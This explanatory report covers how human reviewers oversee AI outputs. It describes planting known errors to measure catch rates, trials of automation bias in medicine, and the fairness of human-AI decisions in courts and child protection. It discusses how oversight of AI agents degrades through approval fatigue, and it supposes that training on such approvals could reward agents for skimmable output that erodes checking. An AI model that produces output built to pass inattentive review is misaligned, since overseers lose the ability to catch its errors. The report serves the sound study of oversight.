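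Complementarity, the proposed replacement, compares the pair's accuracy with that of the human or the machine alone, so it does not show how reliable the pair is. If a machine is right 99.9% of the time and the pair is right 99.8% of the time, the pair lacks complementarity, yet a patient could trust either. Two poor decision-makers can achieve complementarity and still deserve little trust. Complementarity is therefore weak evidence for a patient deciding whether to believe a diagnosis. It is much more useful to a hospital deciding whether to pay for both the radiologist and the machine, provided that the law allows the hospital to use just one.

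## Testing whether people catch the machine's mistakes

A hospital that uses both a radiologist and a machine usually expects the radiologist to catch the machine's mistakes. Ordinary records are poor evidence of whether this happens, because a good machine makes few mistakes. If the machine is wrong in one case out of 200 and a radiologist reviews 2,000 of its reports a year, there are about ten errors to find. Even a radiologist who finds all ten might have a true catch rate of only 74%, since someone with that rate has a 5% chance of catching ten in a row (0.74^10 ≈ 0.05).

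The hospital probably wouldn't know that there had been ten errors, either. When nobody catches an error, nobody records it, unless the patient later turns out to be ill. The hospital can count how often the radiologist overrides the machine, but a low rate could mean that the machine is good or that the radiologist has stopped checking.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that don't rise as the machine's work becomes more complex. These are useful warnings, but they don't measure how many errors get through. To measure that, an evaluator has to know where the errors are, and the surest way to know is to plant them.

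### How to plant errors

Planted errors, which Mitchell and colleagues call canaries, are known mistakes that an evaluator hides in the machine's output. Airports similarly test security staff by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of luggage.

The errors in the test should resemble the ones this machine makes, so the evaluator should copy them from past audits or from a trial run on cases with known answers. Absurd errors are easy to catch and inflate the score. If the machine mostly fails by overlooking faint tumours, a test full of healthy scans labelled as cancer measures the wrong skill. The evaluator should count missed findings and false flags separately.

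Planted errors have to look like ordinary work, with the same format, the same stated confidence and the same place in the queue. Staff should know that the tests happen but not when. Someone must make sure a missed error does no harm. In a clinic, the software can restore the real report as soon as the radiologist signs the altered one, and a coding agent's planted command can go to a dummy server.

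The errors should be rare, because people who seldom see errors have good reason to override less. Signal detection theory, which an earlier section applied to scans, also describes a reviewer who overrides any output that looks wrong enough. If *p* is the share of outputs that are wrong, *d* is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones, and letting an error through is *k* times as bad as overriding a correct output, the best cutoff is

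d/2 + ln((1 − p)/(kp))/d

measured in standard deviations above the average correct output. Here is the best that a reviewer with a *d* of 2 can do if both mistakes are equally bad:

| Outputs that are wrong | Errors caught | Correct outputs overridden |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

A reviewer whose skill stays the same would catch 84% of errors in a test where half the outputs are wrong, but only 10% in a job where one in 100 is. Even if letting an error through is ten times as bad as a needless override, a reviewer using the best cutoff for overriding the machine in that job would catch only 44%. A test with a higher error rate than the job can therefore greatly overstate the share of errors a reviewer will catch at work.

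The evaluator should record false overrides as well as detections, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error. Suppose a machine is wrong in 1% of cases and a reviewer catches 90% of its errors. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer removes nine of the ten errors. If the reviewer also overrides 1% of the correct outputs, that adds about ten new errors, so the review is worthwhile only if the errors it removes do more harm than those it adds.

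Recording the time spent on each case shows how much staff time the checking takes. A sudden rise in review times also suggests that staff have noticed the test, which would spoil the results.

Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge performance. If missing a planted error costs people their bonus, they will learn to spot planted errors, which may not help them spot real ones. A missed planted error could instead lead to a break, a change of task or retraining.

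### How many errors to plant

Suppose a hospital wants to show that its reviewers catch at least 90% of the machine's errors. If the true rate were exactly 90%, the chance of catching *n* planted errors in a row would be 0.9^*n*, which is 5.2% for 28 errors and 4.7% for 29. Reviewers who catch all 29 planted errors have therefore shown, with 95% confidence, a catch rate of at least 90%. If the hospital decides before the test to allow one miss, it needs 46 planted errors to support the same claim. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% takes 59 planted errors without a miss.

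Even reviewers whose true catch rate is 95% have only a 23% chance of passing the test by catching 29 errors in a row, so failing it doesn't show that their catch rate is below 90%.

The test is also slow. If one case in 100 contains a planted error, 29 errors require 2,900 cases, or 58 working days for someone who reviews 50 a day. Spreading the test over ten people takes about six days, but the result then describes the group and could hide one person who misses almost everything. The calculation also assumes that each planted error is an independent trial, which is doubtful if the same tired reader gets three of them in one evening.

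### Two rates to report

Someone who misses a planted error might also have got the case wrong without the machine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 39% with the AI and 71% without it. Without the unaided comparison, an evaluator would have attributed all of the readers' misses to the AI, although they missed many of those cancers without it.

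An evaluator who knows what people would have decided alone can calculate two rates:

- The harm rate is how often wrong advice turns a right person wrong. It is the share of cases with a right first answer and wrong advice in which the final answer is wrong.
- The rescue rate is how often right advice corrects a wrong person. It is the share of cases with a wrong first answer and right advice in which the final answer is right.

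In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, the harm rate was 20% and the rescue rate was 34%. Planted errors measure only the harm rate. Measuring the rescue rate requires cases that people get wrong alone and the machine gets right. Evaluators need both rates because a remedy can easily lower both. For example, a warning to distrust the machine might stop people from adopting its errors but also from accepting its corrections.

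### Doctors and a failing heart-sound classifier

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, made a machine fail on purpose. In this experiment, which *npj Digital Medicine* published in November 2026, 48 physicians classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its answers so that it became less accurate after every ten recordings:

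| Recordings | AI's accuracy | Physicians' accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81% |
| 11–20 | 60% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided physicians' |
| 21–30 | 50% | Higher than the AI's, lower than unaided physicians' |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58% |

The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so physicians could be right only by overriding it. They caught 58% of its errors and went along with the other 42%, even though the researchers had added another clue by pairing each sound with the picture of a different recording.

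Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight: the human-AI pair does better than the AI, or it does at least as well as the human alone. The pair failed to meet the first standard at the start, when the AI was good, and the second at every later step.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 physicians reported that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked explicitly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18.

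#### Why answering first did not help

Half the physicians saw the AI's answer before they heard the recording. The other half classified the sound first and could then revise their answer. Answering first is a cognitive forcing technique, meant to make people think before a machine influences them. In the last block, physicians who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the others, although the researchers had expected the technique to help. The published standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the difference from about 27 points worse to 2 points better. Answering first might therefore have made no difference at that stage, but a large benefit is unlikely.

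Those physicians' first answers were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their confidence in those answers fell, and did so before their trust in the AI fell. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

Siding with the machine would have been reasonable at first. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time and believes that the machine is right 96% of the time, with independent errors. When the two disagree, the odds that the machine is right are 0.96 × 0.2 to 0.04 × 0.8, or six to one. Writing down an answer beforehand does not change those odds. The frequency of disagreement should have changed them, because this physician would expect to disagree with the machine on about two recordings in ten, and in the last block would have disagreed on about eight. People lose count of disagreements,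 so a hospital that asks physicians to answer first could have software count them and alert someone when there are too many.

The experiment has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. Participants had no patient to examine and no other clinical information, and half of the recordings were abnormal. The AI also deteriorated much faster than most real systems would. The order was always the same, so tiredness or practice could have affected the later results. The last block combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so the results don't show how much each contributed. A real malfunction might be subtler, and a busy clinic would have more distractions.

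### Faulty advice from a language model

A language model can give fluent reasons for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of such advice in Pakistan in summer 2025. Forty-four physicians, all with 20 hours of training in how to use AI and judge its output, diagnosed six written cases. One group could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, while the other group's recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases.

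Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with faulty advice averaged 73.3% and the other group 84.9%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the faulty advice did no harm in the three cases without errors, it lowered scores in the other three by about 28 points. Looking at the advice was optional, and about 70% of participants in both groups did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

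As Sánchez points out, everyone in the trial had received the training, so the results don't show whether training helps, only that it didn't make these physicians immune to faulty advice. The trial also compared faulty advice with good advice and had no group without AI. It can't give the harm rate, because some physicians might have made the same mistakes alone.

### Why people miss machine errors

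Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output when one's own judgement or the evidence should have prevailed. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced group rated 82% and 46% correctly. The share of wrong suggestions was far higher than in clinical use, and the ratings affected no patients, so these figures don't predict error rates in a clinic.

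The problem is older than current AI. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites research on mammograms in which experienced physicians failed to overrule 33% to 48% of a system's incorrect advice. The problem may also not be specific to machines. In another experiment that Sánchez reviews, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert.

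Falling vigilance is a separate problem, because a person can miss an error without considering the machine's answer. In the eye-tracking study, the readers' gaze changed only when the AI's prompts were wrong. If software marks the suspicious places on a scan, a reader may search the unmarked places less carefully. Long stretches without an error make it harder to stay alert, and when errors are rare, people also have a reason to demand more evidence before they override the machine.

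Workload makes this worse. If an AI agent asks for approval 200 times a day and a proper check takes three minutes, checking everything takes ten hours. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. They also note that users have to pursue their own goals while checking the agent's plans, tools and results.

People also defer more to AI when its answers are harder to check, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A radiologist can quickly look at a spot that software has marked, but checking a diagnosis may take as much thought as making one. Sánchez suggests this could explain why AI has helped clinicians more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, but no trial has tested the idea.

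Seeing the outcomes doesn't always help people notice that a machine is wrong. DHInsights reports on experiments in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. Physicians then saw whether the patients recovered. In one experiment, patients recovered just as often without the treatment, yet the physicians didn't detect the error. They did no better than members of the public the same researchers had tested earlier.

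### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Having people answer before they see the machine's answer has mixed support. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, citing a 2021 experiment in which such techniques reduced overreliance but users tended to dislike them. The heart-sound experiment found no benefit. The practice may still be worthwhile because the first answers let an evaluator calculate the harm and rescue rates, and it might also preserve people's skill.

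Showing uncertainty worked better in a recent trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which again contained deliberate errors in three cases. Half the physicians also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light for each recommendation. This half scored 7.6 points higher than the other (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

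The trial doesn't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The traffic light is also likely to work better on planted errors than on natural ones. It showed the average rating from three language models from different families. Those models can easily detect an error that a researcher inserted, but they may share ChatGPT's natural errors, much as the two models Shi and colleagues compared tended to err on the same cases. An evaluator should test such a signal on the machine's natural errors before relying on it.

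Explanations can help or hurt, depending on their form. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without help or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help. A bare diagnosis added 5 points and a list of five possible diagnoses added 2.5, but neither gain was statistically significant.

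In a study by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed about 30% of the model's wrong diagnoses when these came with step-by-step reasoning, and between 25% and 31% when they came without an explanation. These figures offer little support for the study's conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians find and correct the model's errors. When the model gave a list of diagnoses, radiologists followed the top one in 63% to 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

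Part of the benefit of step-by-step reasoning came from the model itself, which got 80% of the cases right in that format and 75% with a bare diagnosis. One analysis that adjusted for the model's accuracy still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. Another, limited to cases where the model was equally right or wrong in every format, found no significant advantage. The model gave only four wrong answers in one format and five in another, so the experiment provides little evidence about how explanations affect the harm rate.

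#### Limiting the two rates directly

Another approach limits how often the machine's output is harmful or unhelpful, without trying to change how people think. In the method of Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Round Human—AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements*, the person lists the answers they consider possible and the AI returns its own list. In the simplest version, the AI's list must meet two conditions:

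- If the person's list contains the right answer, the AI's list may omit it at most a fraction ε of the time.
- If the person's list omits the right answer, the AI's list must include it at least 1 − δ of the time.

Noorani and colleagues call the first condition a limit on counterfactual harm. They call the second complementarity, though here the term doesn't mean that the human and machine together do better than either would alone.

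The AI scores how implausible each answer is and applies one cutoff to answers the person has named and another to those they haven't. Suppose a doctor lists pneumonia and heart failure. The AI might keep each one unless it is very implausible, and add a blood clot only if that seems likely enough. In the version for longer conversations, the AI adjusts the cutoffs as the right answers become known, so the long-run guarantee needs no assumptions about how people behave or which cases arrive.

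In a simulated diagnosis task and a study where people solved picture puzzles, the method kept both rates within their limits. Changing the limits also changed people's accuracy in predictable ways.

The guarantee covers the AI's list, so a doctor can still choose the wrong answer from a list that contains the right one. Very long lists would satisfy both conditions without being useful, so the simplest version also minimises their length. The conversational version limits harm as a share of all cases, so if people start with the right answer in only 20% of cases, a 5% limit would allow the AI to drop a quarter of those answers. The method also requires the right answer to be known after each case, and selective labels often prevent that in courts and clinics.

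### What long use does to the person

Most of these experiments last an hour or two. Over months, people may get worse at the task itself and so lose the ability to catch the machine's errors.

The best-known evidence comes from a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews. Four Polish centres had introduced AI that points out polyps during colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel). The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, from the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas (growths that can become cancer) in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association remained after adjusting for other factors.

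Nobody assigned the doctors or patients at random, so the season or some other change over time could explain part of the drop. The mix of patients is a particular concern, because if doctors chose to use the new AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, the patients left for unaided colonoscopies would have had fewer to find. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

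A later trial in Norway found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
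| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). That interval excludes the Polish study's central estimate of 0.69 but is consistent with a drop of about five percentage points.

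Pedersen and colleagues note that they tested doctors after removing the AI, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it for other patients. A loss of vigilance might therefore be real but temporary. The AI also didn't improve the experienced Norwegian doctors' detection rate, so they may never have depended on it. The inexperienced doctors gained about 17 months of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

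Mitchell and colleagues claim more broadly that when people supervise AI agents, "oversight degrades the overseer". The more an agent does, the less its user practises the task and the less they know about the work in progress when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* (2026), an analysis of AI agents in the workplace, also warns that people can slowly lose skills when an agent assists them without replacing them.

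Mitchell and colleagues add that tired users might make the agents worse, because developers often train models on human feedback. If tired users approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, training on their approvals would reward agents for producing more output like that, which would make careful checking even less likely.

One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for people to judge, while an agent takes actions that they must authorise as it works. This difference is real but doesn't establish how large or lasting the damage is. The paper is a position paper with no new measurements. It relies partly on the Polish study and on developers' accounts of their own inattention, and it presents the training loop as a possibility.

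An organisation can measure loss of skill among its staff by switching the machine off for a few randomly chosen cases, where this is safe. Choosing the cases at random removes the concern about the mix of patients, and the unaided cases also give staff practice. Detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power requires about 820 unaided cases in each period. If the machine is off for one case in 20, each period needs about 16,000 cases in total, so a small clinic would have to pool its results with others.

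## Measuring which groups bear the errors

The people who check a machine may catch its mistakes more often for some groups than for others. Suppose software misses 10% of cancers in each of two groups of women, A and B, so an audit of the software alone shows no difference in miss rates. If radiologists then correct 60% of the misses in group A but 30% in group B, the final miss rates are 4% and 7%.

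Human reviewers can offset a machine's bias. If the software misses 8% of cancers in group A and 16% in group B, and radiologists catch half of the missed cancers in group A and three-quarters of those in group B, the combined system misses 4% in both groups. Someone who audited only the software would reject this system despite its equal final error rates, and could approve another in which the reviewers introduce a disparity.

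These sums assume that radiologists never dismiss a cancer the software found. For each group, the full formula is

final miss rate = (machine's miss rate × share of misses left uncorrected) + (machine's detection rate × share of detections dismissed)

If the radiologists in the first example also dismissed 5% of the correct detections in group B, that group's miss rate would be 7% + 4.5% = 11.5%, higher than with the software alone.

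*Rethinking Algorithmic Fairness for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) warns that people who follow a fair algorithm selectively can discriminate more than they did without it. Suppose loan officers approve 50% of applicants in group A and 40% in group B. If a model would approve 60% of each group, but the officers take its advice only for group A, the gap between the groups doubles to 20 points. If the model would instead approve 45% of each, following it for only one group would halve the gap, though officers who followed it for only some applicants within a group could still widen the gap. The paper looks for algorithms whose advice can't make decisions less fair, whichever parts of it people follow, and finds that there may be none if the algorithm must also be fair by itself and more accurate than the humans.

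### Error rates for three arrangements

An evaluator should therefore calculate each group's error rates for the human alone, the machine alone and the human with machine. Here are the misses in the first example, per 100 women with cancer, with an invented figure for the radiologists alone:

| | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Machine alone | 10 | 10 | 0 |
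| Human with machine | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| Change due to advice | −8 | −5 | |
| Change due to overrides | −6 | −3 | |

The change due to advice is the difference in error between the human with the machine and the human alone. It shows what the clinic gained by giving its radiologists the software. The change due to overrides is the difference in error between the human with the machine and the machine alone, which shows what the clinic gained by keeping the radiologists. The two changes aren't parts of one total.

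In this example, the radiologists and the software each treat the groups equally when they work alone, but not when they work together. The gap arises because their errors overlap more in group B, where both miss the same seven cancers, than in group A, where both miss the same four. An evaluator should therefore also calculate the excess joint error for each group.

Each change is a net figure, so the evaluator should also calculate each group's harm and rescue rates. A gap between groups could come from people following the machine too readily or too seldom, which *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) treats as opposite problems.

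Unaided error rates should come from people who haven't been using the machine. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias* concerns people who pick up a biased AI's errors. If radiologists had picked up the machine's errors, their unaided readings would already contain some of its bias, and its advice would appear to have changed their readings less than it did.

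Advice may combine a prediction, such as a risk score, with a recommendation for acting on it, such as "release this defendant." Courts often introduce both at once, which makes their effects hard to separate. The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides how algorithms and humans interact in judges decisions about bail* describes how the researcher Albright avoided this problem by studying Kentucky, where judges already had the predictions when the state added recommendations.

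A difference in overrides between groups doesn't prove that reviewers are biased. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, Virginia judges' departures from an algorithm's sentencing advice tended to mean longer sentences for Black defendants. Prejudice may explain this, or the judges may have known things that were missing from the researchers' data.

Evaluators can measure which groups bear the errors by showing people the same case with only the group changed. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) took real criminal histories and gave each one to Black and white, male and female parole candidates with random names and ages. Forty-eight members of the public then decided cases alone, with AI recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. Their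 decisions showed significantly less ethnic and sex bias with the charts than without any AI, but only marginally less than with the recommendations alone. The researchers generated the bias figures at random, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can use an accurate warning to correct a biased machine.

### Why fairness measures conflict

Three common tests of fairness require groups to have equal false positive rates, equal false negative rates or equal selection rates, meaning the share of each group that the system flags. When the groups have different base rates, a system usually can't pass all three. Here is a risk score applied to 1,000 defendants from each of two groups:

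| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 160 |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False positive rate | 20% | 20% |
| Selection rate | 50% | 32% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 50% |

The error rates are equal, but the selection rates differ by 18 points. When two groups have the same error rates,

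gap in selection rates = gap in base rates × (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate)

which here is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The gap disappears only if the base rates are equal or the score is no better than chance. To equalise selection by flagging more people in group B, the court would have to flag another 180. At most 40 of them would reoffend, so the false positive rate in group B would rise from 20% to at least 37.5%.

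The last row of the table shows a fourth test, predictive parity, which requires a flag to be right equally often in each group. *Man and machine* notes that a model can't have both predictive parity and equal error rates, except in highly unusual circumstances such as equal base rates. It also describes an analysis of 11 studies of pretrial risk scores, most of which found the scores about equally valid across racial groups. That analysis relied on predictive parity, and a test of equal error rates might have given a different answer.

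False positives and false negatives can also fall on different groups. The best-known case is COMPAS, a risk score used in parts of the United States. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) recounts a 2016 investigation by Angwin and colleagues. They found that Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be labelled higher-risk and then not reoffend, while white defendants were much more likely to be labelled lower-risk and then reoffend. The company behind COMPAS preferred another measure of bias. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) supports the view of the legal scholar Deborah Hellman that choosing between such measures is a normative question, so more data won't settle it.

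It helps to ask who each error harms. A wrong flag at a bail hearing harms the defendant, and a missed one may harm a future victim. In cancer screening, both errors harm the patient. Equal selection rates make most sense when selection is itself a burden or a benefit, or when the evaluator distrusts the records that define a correct answer. If the police catch two-thirds of reoffenders in one neighbourhood and one-third in another, two groups that reoffend at the same rate will have different recorded base rates, and error rates calculated from arrests will be wrong for both. *Man and machine* therefore treats outcomes such as missed court dates as more reliable, because they depend less on policing.

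With selective labels, evaluators cannot observe each group's false positive rate. In a randomised trial, however, they can still use Ben-Michael and colleagues' subtraction to measure how much a score changes the number of false positives in each group.

### Small groups

A group's miss rate is calculated only from its members who have the disease, and their number can be tiny. If 100 of 10,000 patients have a disease and a minority group makes up 5% of the patients, only five of its members may have the disease. If the human-machine pair misses one of those five, the group's miss rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.5% to 72%.

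An evaluator needs about 900 diseased people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between miss rates of 4% and 7%. In a screening programme where 0.5% of women have cancer, that means 180,000 women per group. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence of equality. For instance, the Dane County trial's null result held across race and gender, but the interval was wide even for all 1,891 cases together.

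Checking many groups makes false positives more likely. If an evaluator makes ten independent comparisons and no real differences exist, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant at the 5% level. The evaluator should choose the main groups in advance and report a confidence interval for each.

### Risk scores and a defendant's race

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) tested whether people use the same risk score differently for Black and white defendants. In June 2018 they recruited 554 members of the public online. Each participant read profiles of 25 defendants, drawn from a set of 500, and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested or miss court if released. About half also saw a risk score that did not use race, although the profiles listed it.

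Green and Chen measured the score's influence on each defendant's estimate as

influence = (average with the score − average without it) / (score − average without it)

An influence of 0 means that participants ignored the score, and 1 means that they adopted it. When the score was lower than participants' unaided estimate, its influence was almost the same for Black defendants (0.61) and white ones (0.60). When the score was higher, it had 26% more influence for Black defendants (0.68) than for white ones (0.54). Participants also went above the score in 30% of their predictions about Black defendants and 22% of those about white defendants.

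The score had a modest effect on the estimates themselves. Where it pointed to a higher estimate, it raised estimates by 7.5 percentage points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white defendants. That difference was statistically significant only when the researchers analysed each prediction separately instead of averaging by defendant.

The scores made participants' predictions more accurate for both Black and white defendants. For each group, they also moved participants' false positive rate about 39% of the way toward the rate of the scores alone. But participants who saw the scores still had a false positive rate of 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants. Bias in how participants used the scores can't explain all of this difference, because the scores alone also had a higher false positive rate for Black defendants.

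Race was directly associated with the score's upward influence on participants. But once the researchers accounted for other characteristics, race no longer predicted whether participants went above or below the score, while prior convictions did. Black defendants had more prior convictions on average. Since the score already included convictions, participants seem to have counted them twice, much as correlation neglect would predict.

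In a follow-up, *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) tested five ways of presenting the score in the same task, with 1,156 participants, including those who saw no score. Racial differences appeared in all five. They were smallest when people made an estimate before seeing the score and then revised it, which also gave the most accurate predictions. With this method, the racial difference in how far people departed from the score was 0.6 points, compared with 2.3 when people were simply shown the score. The difference in upward influence was 0.07, compared with 0.38, but these two figures aren't quite comparable because the baseline for the 0.07 is each person's own first estimate, while the baseline for the 0.38 is an average across different people.

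### A trial in child protection

*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) describes a randomised trial on real decisions in a Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers choose which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From November 2020 to March 2022, the researchers randomised 4,681 children by household. For children in one arm, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that the child would enter foster care within two years. The score summarised the family's history but didn't include the new allegation. The teams investigated about 30% of cases in each arm.

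Grimon and Mills measured harm through hospital visits rather than the agency's own records. They could observe these visits whether or not anyone had investigated the family. An index of visits associated with maltreatment was 0.05 standard deviations lower in the arm with the score (p = 0.046).

Without the score, this index was higher for Black, Hispanic, female and low-income children than for others. With the score, the gaps were roughly 50% to 80% smaller, but none of these reductions was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result. Grimon and Mills have since traced that result to a software error and corrected it.

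Workers without the tool's score investigated Black children at a rate 20 percentage points higher than the rate for other children. Showing workers the score reduced the rate for Black children by about 13 points, though the estimate is imprecise. The sample included only 170 Black children, about 85 in each arm. If measured harm varied as much among them as among other children, the 95% interval for the tool's effect on harm to them would extend about 0.3 standard deviations on either side of the estimate, which is six times the average effect in the whole trial.

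The algorithm never decided alone which children to investigate, partly because state law requires an investigation of some allegations whatever the score. To simulate what would have happened if it had, Grimon and Mills ranked the children in the control arm by score and selected the top 30%. This would have led to significantly more investigations of Hispanic and low-income children than workers ordered without the score. For all four groups, the estimated gap in investigation rates was smaller when workers used the score than when the algorithm decided alone.

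The claim that the pair was fairer than either party alone is strongest for Black children, since workers without the score showed no detectable gap in investigations by ethnicity, gender or income. The claim also depends on equal investigation rates being the goal. Hispanic and low-income children had more harm-related hospital visits, so investigating them more often might have been right. Grimon and Mills estimate that the extra investigations would not have reduced harm to these children any further, but they assume that an investigation helps children in every group equally.

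### Teachers and harsh marks

A machine may be too harsh on one group and too lenient on another, so it matters whether reviewers correct both kinds of error equally well. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* Each teacher saw one student's exercise, with every answer labelled correct or incorrect, and a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8, which made the suggestion harsh, or 2, which made it lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI.

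When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks that were off by an average of 1.4 points. Labeling the suggestion as AI increased that error by 0.3 points, or 22% (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5 points). When the suggested mark was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

With the AI label, teachers' marks were off by an average of 1.8 points in the lenient case and 1.6 in the harsh one, so they did not correct the AI's lenient errors better than its harsh ones. The label made them less willing to fix harsh errors, which they fixed more fully without it.

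Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw the harsh AI as more competent, but this is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both cases. The experiment also didn't vary the student's race, sex or background, so it shows how a group could bear more uncorrected errors, but not whether any group does.

### What could reconcile the findings

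Race and gender were almost the only things the participants in *Disparate Interactions* knew that the score didn't already include. If they departed from the score, they had little to go on except those two facts and the criminal record, which the score had already counted. The social workers knew what the new allegation was, which the score left out. People may therefore reduce disparities when they have relevant information that the machine lacks, and add to them when they don't.

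The direction of the advice may also matter. In *Disparate Interactions*, the racial difference in influence appeared only when the score was higher than people's own estimate. The child protection tool reduced investigations mainly among Black children with low scores, which gave workers a reason to worry less. Teachers deferred to the AI label only for harsh marks. The follow-up experiment only partly fits this account, because scores below people's own estimates had slightly more influence for white defendants.

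A score may also change what people care about. Green and Chen's *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) raises the concern that scores make people focus more on reducing risk, at the expense of other values. This possibility applies less to the social workers, because they investigated about the same share of families with or without the tool. They also made decisions in teams, and the tool improved some measures of equity more in larger teams, although team sizes were not randomly assigned.

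Chance could also explain some of the disagreement, since the reductions in harm gaps in Colorado were not statistically significant. Scores that hardly change decisions can't change disparities much. When Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores in 2011, the scores recommended release without money bail for 90% of defendants, but the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, before falling back. Green and Chen cite an analysis that found no effect on racial disparities there.

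A trial could test the first explanation by randomising whether reviewers see information that the machine lacks and comparing how each group's error rates change.

### Fewer errors overall but more for one group

Suppose a human working alone makes errors in 10% of cases in both a large group and a small one. When the human works with a machine, the error rate falls to 6% in the large group and rises to 13% in the small one.

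| | Group A (9,000 people) | Group B (1,000 people) | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Human with machine | 540 | 130 | 670 |
| Machine used for group A only | 540 | 100 | 640 |

Someone who cares only about total harm will prefer the second row to the first, because 360 people gain and 30 lose.

Others give extra weight to people who are already badly off. If group B is poorer or has suffered past discrimination, an error may also harm its members more. On this view, the machine is acceptable unless an error in group B counts at least 12 times as much as one in group A. An evaluator can report this threshold without deciding what the weight should be.

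A stricter rule is that no group may become worse off, which excludes the second row at any weight. In that row, the extra errors fall on an identifiable group that gets nothing in return, as in the earlier example of wheelchair users and self-driving cars.

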